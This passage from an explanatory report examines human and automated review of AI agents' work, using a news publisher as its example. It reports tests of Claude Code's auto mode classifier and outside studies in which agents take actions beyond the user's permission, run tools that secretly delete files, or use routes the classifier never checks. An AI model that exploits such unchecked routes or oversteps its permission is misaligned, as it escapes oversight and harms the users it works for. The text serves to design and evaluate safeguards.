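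The publisher can get most of both benefits by sending each brief to the editor who knows the material and letting an editor with nothing to review take the oldest brief from the other desk. The borrowed brief takes a minute longer to review, but the editor would otherwise have been idle. This works only if the second editor can judge the text. An editor who doesn't read Korean, for example, can't check a brief against a Korean source.

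Software teams have arrived at similar ideas. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about code that AI agents submit for review. Respondents proposed safeguards including limits on the queue and routing each change to the people who own that part of the code. They also said that how hard a change is to review depends on what arrives with it, such as a clear reason for the change and evidence that someone tested it. When these are missing, the reviewer has to work out the reason and test the change. For a news brief, the equivalent is the source passage next to each figure, which an agent can supply before the brief enters the queue.

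### A company that doubled its output

Software development has the best measurements of what happens when AI gives people more work to review. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges them into the shared code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

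The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Not all of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, and their main estimate of AI's effect was a factor of 1.46. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

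The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, a larger increase than in output per developer. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. If the publisher's one editor faced the same increase, 24 briefs would arrive an hour, but the editor can review only 15.

The company kept the queue from growing endlessly by sending less work to people. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewing 68% of briefs wouldn't solve the problem for a publisher with one editor,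 who would still have to review 16 of the 24 briefs that arrive each hour.

AI-written changes also took longer to reach a final decision. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was announced, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision, and about 22% longer from the first commit to the final decision. They also received about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision.

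Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025. This figure fell in 2026 mainly because more changes went without detailed human review, so the drop doesn't show that the queue had recovered. For changes that did receive a human review with comments, the same measure was about 63 hours before the increase, peaked near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

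The available signs of quality showed no sudden decline. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% at the start to 85% at the end, which He and colleagues consider a slight drift, and AI-written changes were as likely to be merged as others. The share that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. An AI-written change was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature.

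These results are weaker evidence for dropping review than they first appear. A merge rate is less informative when reviewers are more lenient, and reversal counts leave out defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company may also have applied its labels to safer changes. Programmers can often reverse a bad change, whereas the publisher can't recall a newsletter. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other organisations may see a smaller increase in output.

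### Review load elsewhere in 2026

Reviewers at a much larger company report the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a multinational software company in July and August 2026. Since colleagues began writing code with AI, 56% of respondents had found it harder to keep up with the volume and pace of review, and 22% had found it easier. Overly large changes had recently been a problem at least half of the time for 47%.

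Developers who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, possibly because people with too much to review are the ones who try it. Yet 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Only about 9% of those invited took part, and developers with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The strategies that respondents rated most helpful included better support for reviewers and moving work to the person who wrote the change, for example by having them check it before submitting it.

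Faster review can also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examined open-source projects after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. At first, projects that adopted it received many more pull requests, and their maintainers had more to review. Human contributions later declined, but the increase from automated accounts continued. Reviews of human contributions became faster, while contributions from automated accounts took longer to review and merge. The queueing formula assumes a fixed arrival rate, but this study suggests that the rate isn't fixed. If the publisher's editor becomes faster, a manager may respond by adding another language.

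The evidence on whether people are reviewing less is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from open-source AI projects. Human reviewers wrote roughly half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, even on changes that showed no signs of AI use. The drop could partly reflect longer code, so it doesn't prove that people read half as carefully.

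In contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that human review of agents' work on public GitHub projects had become more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for work by people. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human work was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. A publisher measuring its own review coverage faces a similar decision about whether to count approval by the editor who commissioned the brief.

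### What reviewer time costs

Reviewer time can be the largest running cost of an agent. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight often makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer service agent in banking, and tokens 20% to 25%. The estimate is for such agents in general, not a measurement of one bank's system, and the article doesn't explain how McKinsey calculated it.

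The publisher can estimate its own cost per brief. As of July 2026, McKinsey lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If the agents read 40,000 tokens and write 5,000 for each brief, the model costs 35 cents. The editor's four minutes cost $4, or 92% of the total. Halving the model cost would save less than 18 cents per brief, while a layout that shortens each review by 30 seconds would save 50 cents.

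At $60 an hour, one editor costs $5 for each of the 12 briefs, which includes paying for the 12 spare minutes unless they go to other useful work. A second editor would raise this to $10 and, with a shared queue, cut the average turnaround from 20 minutes to just under 5. Paying an extra $5 per brief to save about 15 minutes makes sense if each minute of delay costs the publisher more than 33 cents.

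For routine briefs that is probably too much. In the earlier example, the gate was worthwhile only if delay cost less than $2 per brief, or ten cents a minute with a 20-minute turnaround. If the queue grows until turnaround reaches an hour, the limit falls to about three cents a minute, and the gate may stop being worthwhile even though the editor's work hasn't changed.

### Limiting the queue

A publisher that can't afford a second editor can limit how many briefs enter the queue. For example, the orchestrator could assign no new reports while eight briefs are in the queue, including the one under review. If arrivals and review times are random, as the formula assumes, the publisher would turn away about 4% of reports, or roughly one every two hours. The average turnaround for the rest would fall from 20 minutes to 14. On a busy day with 15 reports an hour, the publisher would turn away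 11% of them, but the queue would stop at eight briefs instead of growing without end.

The calculation treats the agents' drafting time as negligible. In practice, the limit should also count drafts in progress, because otherwise ten workers could finish at once and exceed it.

With a limit, someone has to decide which stories matter. Otherwise stories can lose their value while they wait, without anyone having chosen which ones. A brief about this morning's strike, for example, may be worthless by the time the editor reaches it. The publisher could let urgent reports exceed the limit, but only in small numbers. *Flow-by-Flow* includes a similar route for submissions above the normal allowance, and points out that this route needs its own capacity or a second queue will form in front of it.

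### What to monitor

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds that limit, it recommends slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. The publisher needs a few measurements to notice an overload in time. The warning levels below are suggestions for its queue of 12 briefs an hour.

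| Measurement | How to calculate it | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest item | Time since the oldest undecided brief entered the queue | More than 60 minutes |
| Utilisation | Arriving briefs × average review time, divided by the time the editor was available | Above 85% over a day |
| Expired requests | Briefs that reached the two-hour limit without a decision | More than three a week |
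| Reviews skipped | Share of published briefs whose approval record names no person | Any rise that nobody decided on |

The age of the oldest item shows a problem sooner than average turnaround, which usually covers only finished reviews. If the editor leaves at 10:00, the average stays at 20 minutes even though no briefs are being reviewed. A reminder after 15 minutes would come too early, because 47% of briefs take longer than that at this load. It would go off several times an hour, and the editor would learn to ignore it.

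Few requests expire until the queue gets close to its capacity. With 12 briefs an hour, about one in 400 would take more than two hours, or roughly one a week. With 14 an hour, about one in seven would, although expired briefs would shorten the queue a little. Expired briefs never reach readers, so nobody complains about them, and a report that counts only published briefs will omit them.

The count of skipped reviews should distinguish between those skipped by a person, by an automatic rule and by reuse of an earlier approval. The company that He and colleagues studied officially measured merged pull requests, which showed that output had doubled but not that human review had fallen. Approvals without comments should also be counted separately, since reviewers under pressure may read less closely.

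These measurements need a named owner. tianpan.co's *The Approval Queue That Became Your Critical Path*, an opinion piece, describes how the reviewers and the team that builds the agents can both report good results while customers wait on a queue that neither group manages. It proposes an owner who is responsible for the whole time from request to result and can slow the agents or call in more reviewers.

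At this publisher, a production manager could own the queue. The editor shouldn't, because the editor has the least time to deal with it when it is longest. The manager would have permission to pause new assignments and to call a second editor as soon as the first has been away for half an hour. By then six briefs are waiting, which would take the first editor two hours to clear alone.

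## How many errors reviewers catch, and which reviews can be dropped

The publisher could also shorten the queue by reviewing less, but to do that safely, it needs to know what its reviews catch. In the earlier cost example, the editor had to catch 40% of serious errors to cover the cost of editing. People caught far fewer in a large test that Anthropic published in August 2026, although they were approving computer commands, not reading news.

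### People and a classifier review the same commands

Anthropic published the test when it changed the default setting of Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. In the new default, auto mode, a model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block these actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic calls the commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't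 judge how obvious the danger was.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same however long the session ran.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, and an agent that stops less often gets more work done. According to the same article, business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

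The test also has limits unrelated to who ran it. The testers had little reason to protect an environment that wasn't theirs. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the comparison, even though a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing too many, but part of it could come from differences between testers, because those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

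Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the argument about fatigue convincing, but he noted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asked for independent confirmation. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which is the reasoning behind credential confinement.

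### Why a high approval rate proves little

An approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether reviewers read what they approve. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe. If 2% of the publisher's briefs contain a serious error, an editor who finds every one approves 98 briefs in 100, and so does an editor who rejects two at random.

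Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People may well read plans more closely than commands. But a plan's approach and order of steps also give them more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

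*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so closer reading wouldn't have helped much. Some reports involved both problems.

People do better when judging requests is their main task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The table compares the participants who had to allow or deny every action with Anthropic's testers and the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues'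 study of approval screens.

| Reviewers | Bad requests among those they saw | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's coding study | One planted per session | 13.6% |
| 34 people in Yan's study who allowed or denied each action themselves | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| 80 volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study | Half | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |

People refused more often in the studies where bad requests were more common, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that this was the cause. Yan's participants may also have wanted some of the extra actions. Most of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but not very harmful.

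The publisher's editor doesn't match any of these groups. The editor spends four minutes with a brief and its source, which is much closer to the careful judgment in the last two studies, but serious errors are rare, as in the first. The 13.6% is therefore a reason to be wary of quick approvals, and the publisher has to measure its own editor's rate.

### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action. Actions that only read or search run without a check, as do those that the user's own narrow rules allow. Changes to files inside the project also run without a check, because programmers can review and reverse them later. Everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier.

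The classifier has two stages. A quick first stage allows or blocks each action, erring towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier towards approval and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching it directly.

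Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went too far | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

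In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. An automated reviewer at the publisher could make the same mistake by treating an editor's note to "get the strike story out quickly" as permission to send the brief out unread.

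When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decisions back to a person. If nobody is there to ask, it stops the agent.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, reports that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. If those sessions averaged about 26 actions, false alarms alone would produce the same figure. A publisher that counts blocks should also have someone check how many were correct.

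### Results from outside tests

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In the other test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. This result is weak evidence about the classifier, because even with no safeguards switched on, only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models.

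Tests that Anthropic didn't commission found many more misses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests with ambiguous scope. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computer where other people's jobs have similar names. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission, and auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of them.

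In 51 of those 115 cases, the agent edited a file inside the project, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also ran their tests in spring 2026, before Anthropic's later improvements. Still, a publisher could easily leave a route unchecked too. If its automated reviewer checks new briefs but not corrections to live pages, an agent could put a false figure on the website through the correction tool.

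*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different weakness, using 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run an ordinary-looking tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each had a matching task with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for an agent with no approval step. The researchers had replaced both the agent's model and the classifier's, so the result applies more to auto mode's method than to Anthropic's product.

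They then tried their own approach, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed. Inside Claude Code, this cut harm to 6.9%. In their own test software, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. So the reviewer had mainly lacked evidence, and making it stricter would have blocked more good work. A publisher's automated reviewer needs the Portuguese source for the same reason. It can't detect from the English draft alone that the port authority's reply is missing.

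### When the reviewer shares the writer's mistakes

Even a reviewer that has the source text may repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. In Portugal, *bilião* means a million million, so "um bilião de euros" is a trillion euros. If the translating worker writes "a billion", a reviewer built on the same model may misread the word the same way and approve the brief.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models as code reviewers and used other Claude models to grade the reviews. It mentions this as a problem with its method, because language models can favour output that resembles their own.

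Suppose the publisher's automated reviewer is a model that catches 89% of the errors that only the writing model makes and none of the errors that both models make. If a third of the writing model's errors are shared, the reviewer catches 59% overall. A reviewer from another provider would probably share fewer errors with the writing model, but two models trained on much of the same text may still misread the same word.

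One reply to this objection is to add fixed rules, which don't depend on a model's judgment. A few lines of code can flag *bilião* every time it appears in a source, or any figure in the brief that doesn't appear in the original. The companies in Vorwerck's article combine such rules with a model's judgment. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands outright and let the classifier judge the rest. One manager at Garner Health has told auto mode never to approve messages to other people, so he decides on those himself, and the same rule would cover publishing a brief.

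Anthropic's test suggests that having a person look quickly at what the models let through adds little. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of these. If human and machine misses had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too. Human review is more useful where the automated reviewer is known to be weak or a mistake would do serious harm, provided the person has time to read. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

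### Replaying 271,035 past decisions

An organisation with records of past reviews can estimate what would have happened if it had skipped some of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues did this with 271,035 recorded decisions from three public collections in their work on guarded commits. They tried two ways of avoiding a review. The first reuses an earlier decision on matching material, and the second adds simple rules, such as approving code changes that affect only documentation.

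| Recorded reviews | Number | Avoided by reuse alone | Disagreement | Avoided by reuse and rules | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% (no rule) | 27.6% |

Disagreement means that the automatic decision differed from the one a person had recorded. The percentages look small because they are shares of all reviews, including those that people would still have done. Among the avoided reviews alone, disagreement was about 1% for code, 42% for translations and 38% for writing suggestions. Where 72% of reviews were skipped, the person had decided differently in more than a third of the skipped cases.

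The jump for translations came from a single rule, which lets short, low-risk segments skip review. It avoided another 8.21% of reviews, or about 19,400 segments. People had decided differently on about 12,300 of those segments, or 63%.

To find out why, Bindschaedler and colleagues ran a keyword search on all 25,004 disagreements among the avoided translation reviews. In 1,768 cases people had smoothed awkward wording, in 1,531 they had moved phrases and in 145 they had changed a term. The rule didn't check for any of these problems. The search left 86% of the disagreements unexplained, and nobody checked its labels by hand.

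The replay counts disagreements between the reviewer and the rule, and not all of them are errors. Replacing a clumsy phrase counts as much as correcting a false number, though a second editor might have left the phrase alone. The replay also misses some errors, because if a tired reviewer approved a wrong translation and the rule would have approved it too, that counts as agreement. The 63% may therefore overstate the harm from the translation rule, while the 0.1% for code may leave some harm uncounted.

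A publisher that replays its own records should have someone sort a sample of the disagreements between the rule and the editor by seriousness. Suppose the editor had changed 63% of the briefs that the rule would skip, and one in 20 of those edits corrected a fact. Then about 3% of the skipped briefs would have gone out with a factual error. If only 2% of the publisher's briefs overall have a serious error, the rule would be skipping riskier briefs than average, which are the wrong ones to skip.

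### Five ways to review less

The publisher can compare its options by how much reading each one saves and how many errors still get caught. The table assumes that the editor catches 60% of the serious errors in the briefs they read. That figure and the other shares are made up, so the publisher would have to replace them with its own.

| Method | Briefs read per hour | Reading time | Serious errors caught |
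|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 12 | 48 minutes | 60% |
| Batching: one decision covers all four channels | 12 | 48 minutes | 60% |
| Reuse: skip the 5% of briefs that match earlier ones, with 1% of errors | 11.4 | 46 minutes | 59% |
| Rule: skip the 25% that are short and low-risk, with 10% of errors | 9 | 36 minutes | 54% |
| Exceptions: read only the 20% that a model flags, with 80% of errors | 2.4 | 10 minutes | 48% |
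| Sampling: read a random quarter | 3 | 12 minutes | 15% |

Approving items in batches saves clicks, but the reviewer still has to read every item. Reusing an earlier approval is safe when the new text exactly matches the approved text, but this rarely happens with news. Reuse would suit a standard paragraph about an exchange rate or an organisation better than a whole brief.

Sampling catches few errors because most briefs go out unread. It is mainly useful for measuring how often unread briefs are wrong, so it works best as a check on another method.

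Reviewing only exceptions saves the most reading, and in this example it still catches four-fifths of the errors the editor would catch by reading everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this case by comparing two imaginary systems, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. The system that sends 500 can be less safe, even though it looks safer, because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs for a dangerous one.

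Sending people fewer requests doesn't guarantee better decisions, however. For one group in Yan's study, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven actions that went too far, but participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by the group that decided on every action. So the share of errors that an exceptions-only system catches is the share the model flags multiplied by the share the person then stops. The publisher could raise the second number by having the model show the editor the passage it doubts, and by asking for a written reason whenever the editor overrules the model.

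Yan's third group wrote its own standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They got 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but didn't reliably save time once setup time was counted. They also blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, the lowest share of the three groups. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully random. A publisher that writes a rule to save its editor's time should make sure the rule settles at least some cases without asking the editor.

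### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Anthropic's vendor measured the testers' attention by planting something they should have refused. A publisher can test its editor the same way, by adding one error to a sound brief, leaving the source unchanged and putting the brief in the queue with the others.

The errors should come from the publisher's own history, such as past corrections and rejected drafts, because invented errors tend to be too obvious. A good set would include a changed figure, a missing attribution such as "the union said", a wrong name and a reply that the draft left out.

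Before the first test, the engineers need to make sure that a planted brief can't go out. They can give the executor a list of the planted texts' hashes and have it refuse those texts even with a valid approval. The editor should know that there will be tests, but not when, and should learn the result soon after each one. Otherwise the tests can seem like traps, and the editor may waste time looking for tricks.

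Suppose the publisher plants 50 errors over four weeks, which is two or three a day. Reviewing them takes 200 minutes, or $200 of the editor's time. If the editor catches 30, the measured rate is 60%, and the true rate probably lies between 46% and 72%. The publisher can conclude that the editor catches more than the 40% needed to cover the cost of the editing time, but 50 errors are too few to judge each kind of error separately. If ten of them were missing attributions and the editor caught six, the true rate for those could be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

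Some of the planted errors should come late in the shift. At 12 briefs an hour, the editor reaches the fiftieth after a little more than four hours. If the catch rate is much lower by then, a longer break or a change of editor may help more than new software. The share of planted errors should stay low, because an editor who finds a mistake in every fifth brief will read more suspiciously than usual, and the test will overstate the normal catch rate.

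The automated reviewer should get the same 50 briefs, and many more, since running it costs almost nothing. It should also get sound briefs, to show how often it blocks good work. The publisher can then count the errors that the editor caught and the automated reviewer missed. If there are almost none, having the editor reread everything the automated reviewer approves is probably a waste of time. If the editor finds most of the missing attributions and the automated reviewer finds most of the wrong figures, the publisher needs both.

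### Dropping a review and restoring it

A publisher can test a new rule before it takes effect. The software records which briefs the rule would have skipped, but the editor still reads them all. This takes no extra editing time and lets the publisher compare the rule with the editor's actual decisions. If the rule would skip three briefs an hour, the publisher will have 150 to compare after just over six eight-hour days.

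If an editor who catches only 60% of errors finds no serious ones in those 150 briefs, the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 3.3%. The limit would be 2% if the editor caught every error. A limit of 3.3% isn't very reassuring for briefs that are supposed to be safer than average. The publisher could keep reviewing them for another few weeks, or have a second person reread the 150 briefs with more time.

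Once the rule is in force, someone should still read a random sample of the briefs it skips. The publisher should decide in advance what would bring the review back, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards. Reasonable grounds include:

- one skipped brief with an error serious enough to bring a legal claim
- two serious factual errors in a month's sample
- a clear drop in the share of planted errors that the automated reviewer catches
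- a new model, prompt or source, until the rule has passed its trial again

The last of these is easy to overlook because nothing has visibly gone wrong. A rule that was safe for short briefs from a Portuguese news agency may not be once the same desk starts taking reports from a political party's website.

Restoring a review also takes time that the editor may no longer have. Suppose the publisher used the rule to raise output from 12 briefs an hour to 15, with three going out unread. If it then withdraws the rule, all 15 go to an editor who can review exactly 15 an hour, and the queue starts to grow. The production manager would then have to slow the agents or call in a second editor that day.

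## Placing approval gates in a publishing workflow

The publisher has to decide when to use the editor's four minutes between the first idea for a brief and its last correction. An editor who reads the brief before the last rewrite hasn't seen what subscribers will get, but one who reads it only at the end may be the first person to notice that the story wasn't worth covering.

### From commission to correction

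A commission is the instruction to cover a story, including the source report, the angle and the length. Agents can watch the news agencies' feeds and propose commissions. Changes take the least work at this stage, because there is no draft yet. Requiring approval for every commission makes the agents wait for permission that the editor nearly always gives, but without any approval they may write up a strike that the publisher covered yesterday, or an advertisement laid out as news.

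During research, agents can read public pages and save notes without approval, and the editor can add or rule out a source with one sentence. Requiring approval for every lookup would flood the editor with requests that need no judgment. But some research steps involve contacting other people. If an agent emails the dockworkers' union for comment, the union will treat it as an approach from the publisher, so a person should approve that message first.

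Agents can also draft alone, since a draft stays inside the publisher's systems. The editor could still change the structure easily at this point, but would have to read the text again after later changes. For a 150-word brief, a gate here takes more time than it saves.

Next, a worker can compare the draft's names, figures and attributions with the source. A wrong figure is easy to correct at this stage, before it can spread to the newsletter line and social media post that other workers write. Human approval would come too early here, because a later edit can introduce an error into a sentence that passed the check. If no worker runs the check, the editor has to make the whole comparison in the same four minutes.

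During editing, agents can suggest cuts and apply the house style, and the editor can still easily change any wording. The main approval gate belongs after editing, when the text has stopped changing, because an earlier gate would let unapproved edits reach readers.

Some briefs also need a legal check. An agent can flag a brief that accuses someone, names a child or reports on a trial, but it shouldn't clear one. A lawyer can often fix the problem by changing a few words or leaving out a name. Sending all 12 briefs an hour to the lawyer would create a second queue. Without a legal gate, though, the editor would have to spot libel alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design has route-specific approvals, so only flagged briefs need to go to the lawyer. The lawyer should decide before the editor gives final approval, because the executor would block a brief that was changed afterwards.

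An agent can then choose a publication time within limits the editor has approved. Changing the time does no harm until the brief goes out. Approving each time separately would add 12 small decisions an hour, but without limits, a brief written on Monday could appear on Thursday.

No one needs to review the brief again during publishing and distribution if the executors send exactly what the editor approved. By then, only the website and the app are still easy to change, so a reviewer would mostly reread approved text. But if the executors don't check the approval record, a changed or unapproved brief could go out.

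After publication, agents can compare new reports with published briefs and draft corrections. The editor should approve each correction before it goes out, while it is still easy to reword, because a worker could otherwise put a new error on a live page. Corrections should go to the front of the approval queue, since waiting in line would leave the old error up for another 20 minutes on average.

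### Early approval, final approval or both

The editor could approve the commission, the finished brief or both. Suppose two of the 12 commissions each hour are bad, and the editor can recognise a bad commission in 20 seconds. As before, the editor catches 60% of serious errors when reading a finished brief.

| Where the editor approves | Editor's time per hour | Bad stories the agents write up | Serious factual errors caught |
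|---|---|---|---|
| Commission only | 4 minutes | None | None |
| Finished brief only | 48 minutes | 2 | 60% |
| Both | 44 minutes | None | 60% |

If the only approval gate is at the end, the agents research, translate, check and adapt both bad stories before anyone decides whether to run them. The model fees are small, about 70 cents an hour at the earlier estimate of 35 cents per brief. The editor's time costs more, $8 for eight minutes, though an editor who rejects a bad story after the first line would use less time.

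If the only approval gate is early, factual errors get through because the editor approves the story before the text exists. The editor can approve a good story, and the resulting brief can still report two months of unpaid wages as two years.

Using both gates takes less time than using only the final one if more than one commission in 12 is bad, because the early check takes 20 seconds and saves a four-minute review whenever it stops a bad story. If only one in 50 is bad, the editor spends four minutes an hour on early checks to save about one minute of final review. The early gate also adds delay. If commissions wait in the same queue as finished briefs, every story waits twice.

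For short briefs, a written rule can replace most of these early approvals. The editor approves a set of news agencies and subjects and a maximum age for reports, and the agents ask only about stories outside those limits. An investigation that will take a week should get its own approval at the start, even if the editor needs half an hour to think about it.

### One approval for four channels

If an editor approved each channel separately, there would be 48 decisions an hour. At four minutes each, those decisions would take 192 minutes, or the full time of 3.2 editors. At 80% utilisation, the publisher would need four editors.

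The second, third and fourth decisions might go faster, since the editor has already read the text. If each took one minute, a brief would need seven minutes and 12 briefs would need 84, which is still more than a single editor can do. Approving each finished brief once takes 12 decisions and 48 minutes. The four executors then check the same approval record and publish.

This saving depends on all four channels carrying what the editor read. A worker that adapts the Santos brief can change several things that an approval of its text doesn't cover:

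- **Headline:** The approved headline is "Santos dockworkers strike over wages, union says." To fit the app, a worker shortens it to "Santos port fails to pay dockworkers."
- **Social media summary:** A post mentions the union's claim and leaves out the port authority's reply.
- **Image:** A photograph of police at an older protest makes a peaceful strike look violent.
- **Audience:** The editor expected the brief to reach readers who follow Brazil, but the app sends an alert to every subscriber.
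- **Timing:** The text is accurate at 11:00 and out of date by 18:00.

A channel version needs its own approval if a person or a model has chosen words, a picture, an audience or a time that the editor hasn't approved. It doesn't need one if ordinary code made it from approved material without choosing or leaving out anything, for example by copying the whole headline and adding a link. Cutting counts as choosing, because removing even one complete sentence could take out the port authority's reply.

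Social media posts may need approval even though they are short, because Bindschaedler and colleagues' rule for short translations mostly let through passages that people had edited.

The editor can approve several versions in one review. If the workers write the newsletter line, the social media post and the alert before the brief enters the queue, the screen can show them together with the picture, the audience and the permitted publication times. The editor can then, for example, approve the website and newsletter versions but reject the social media post, and the approval record can list what each executor may send.

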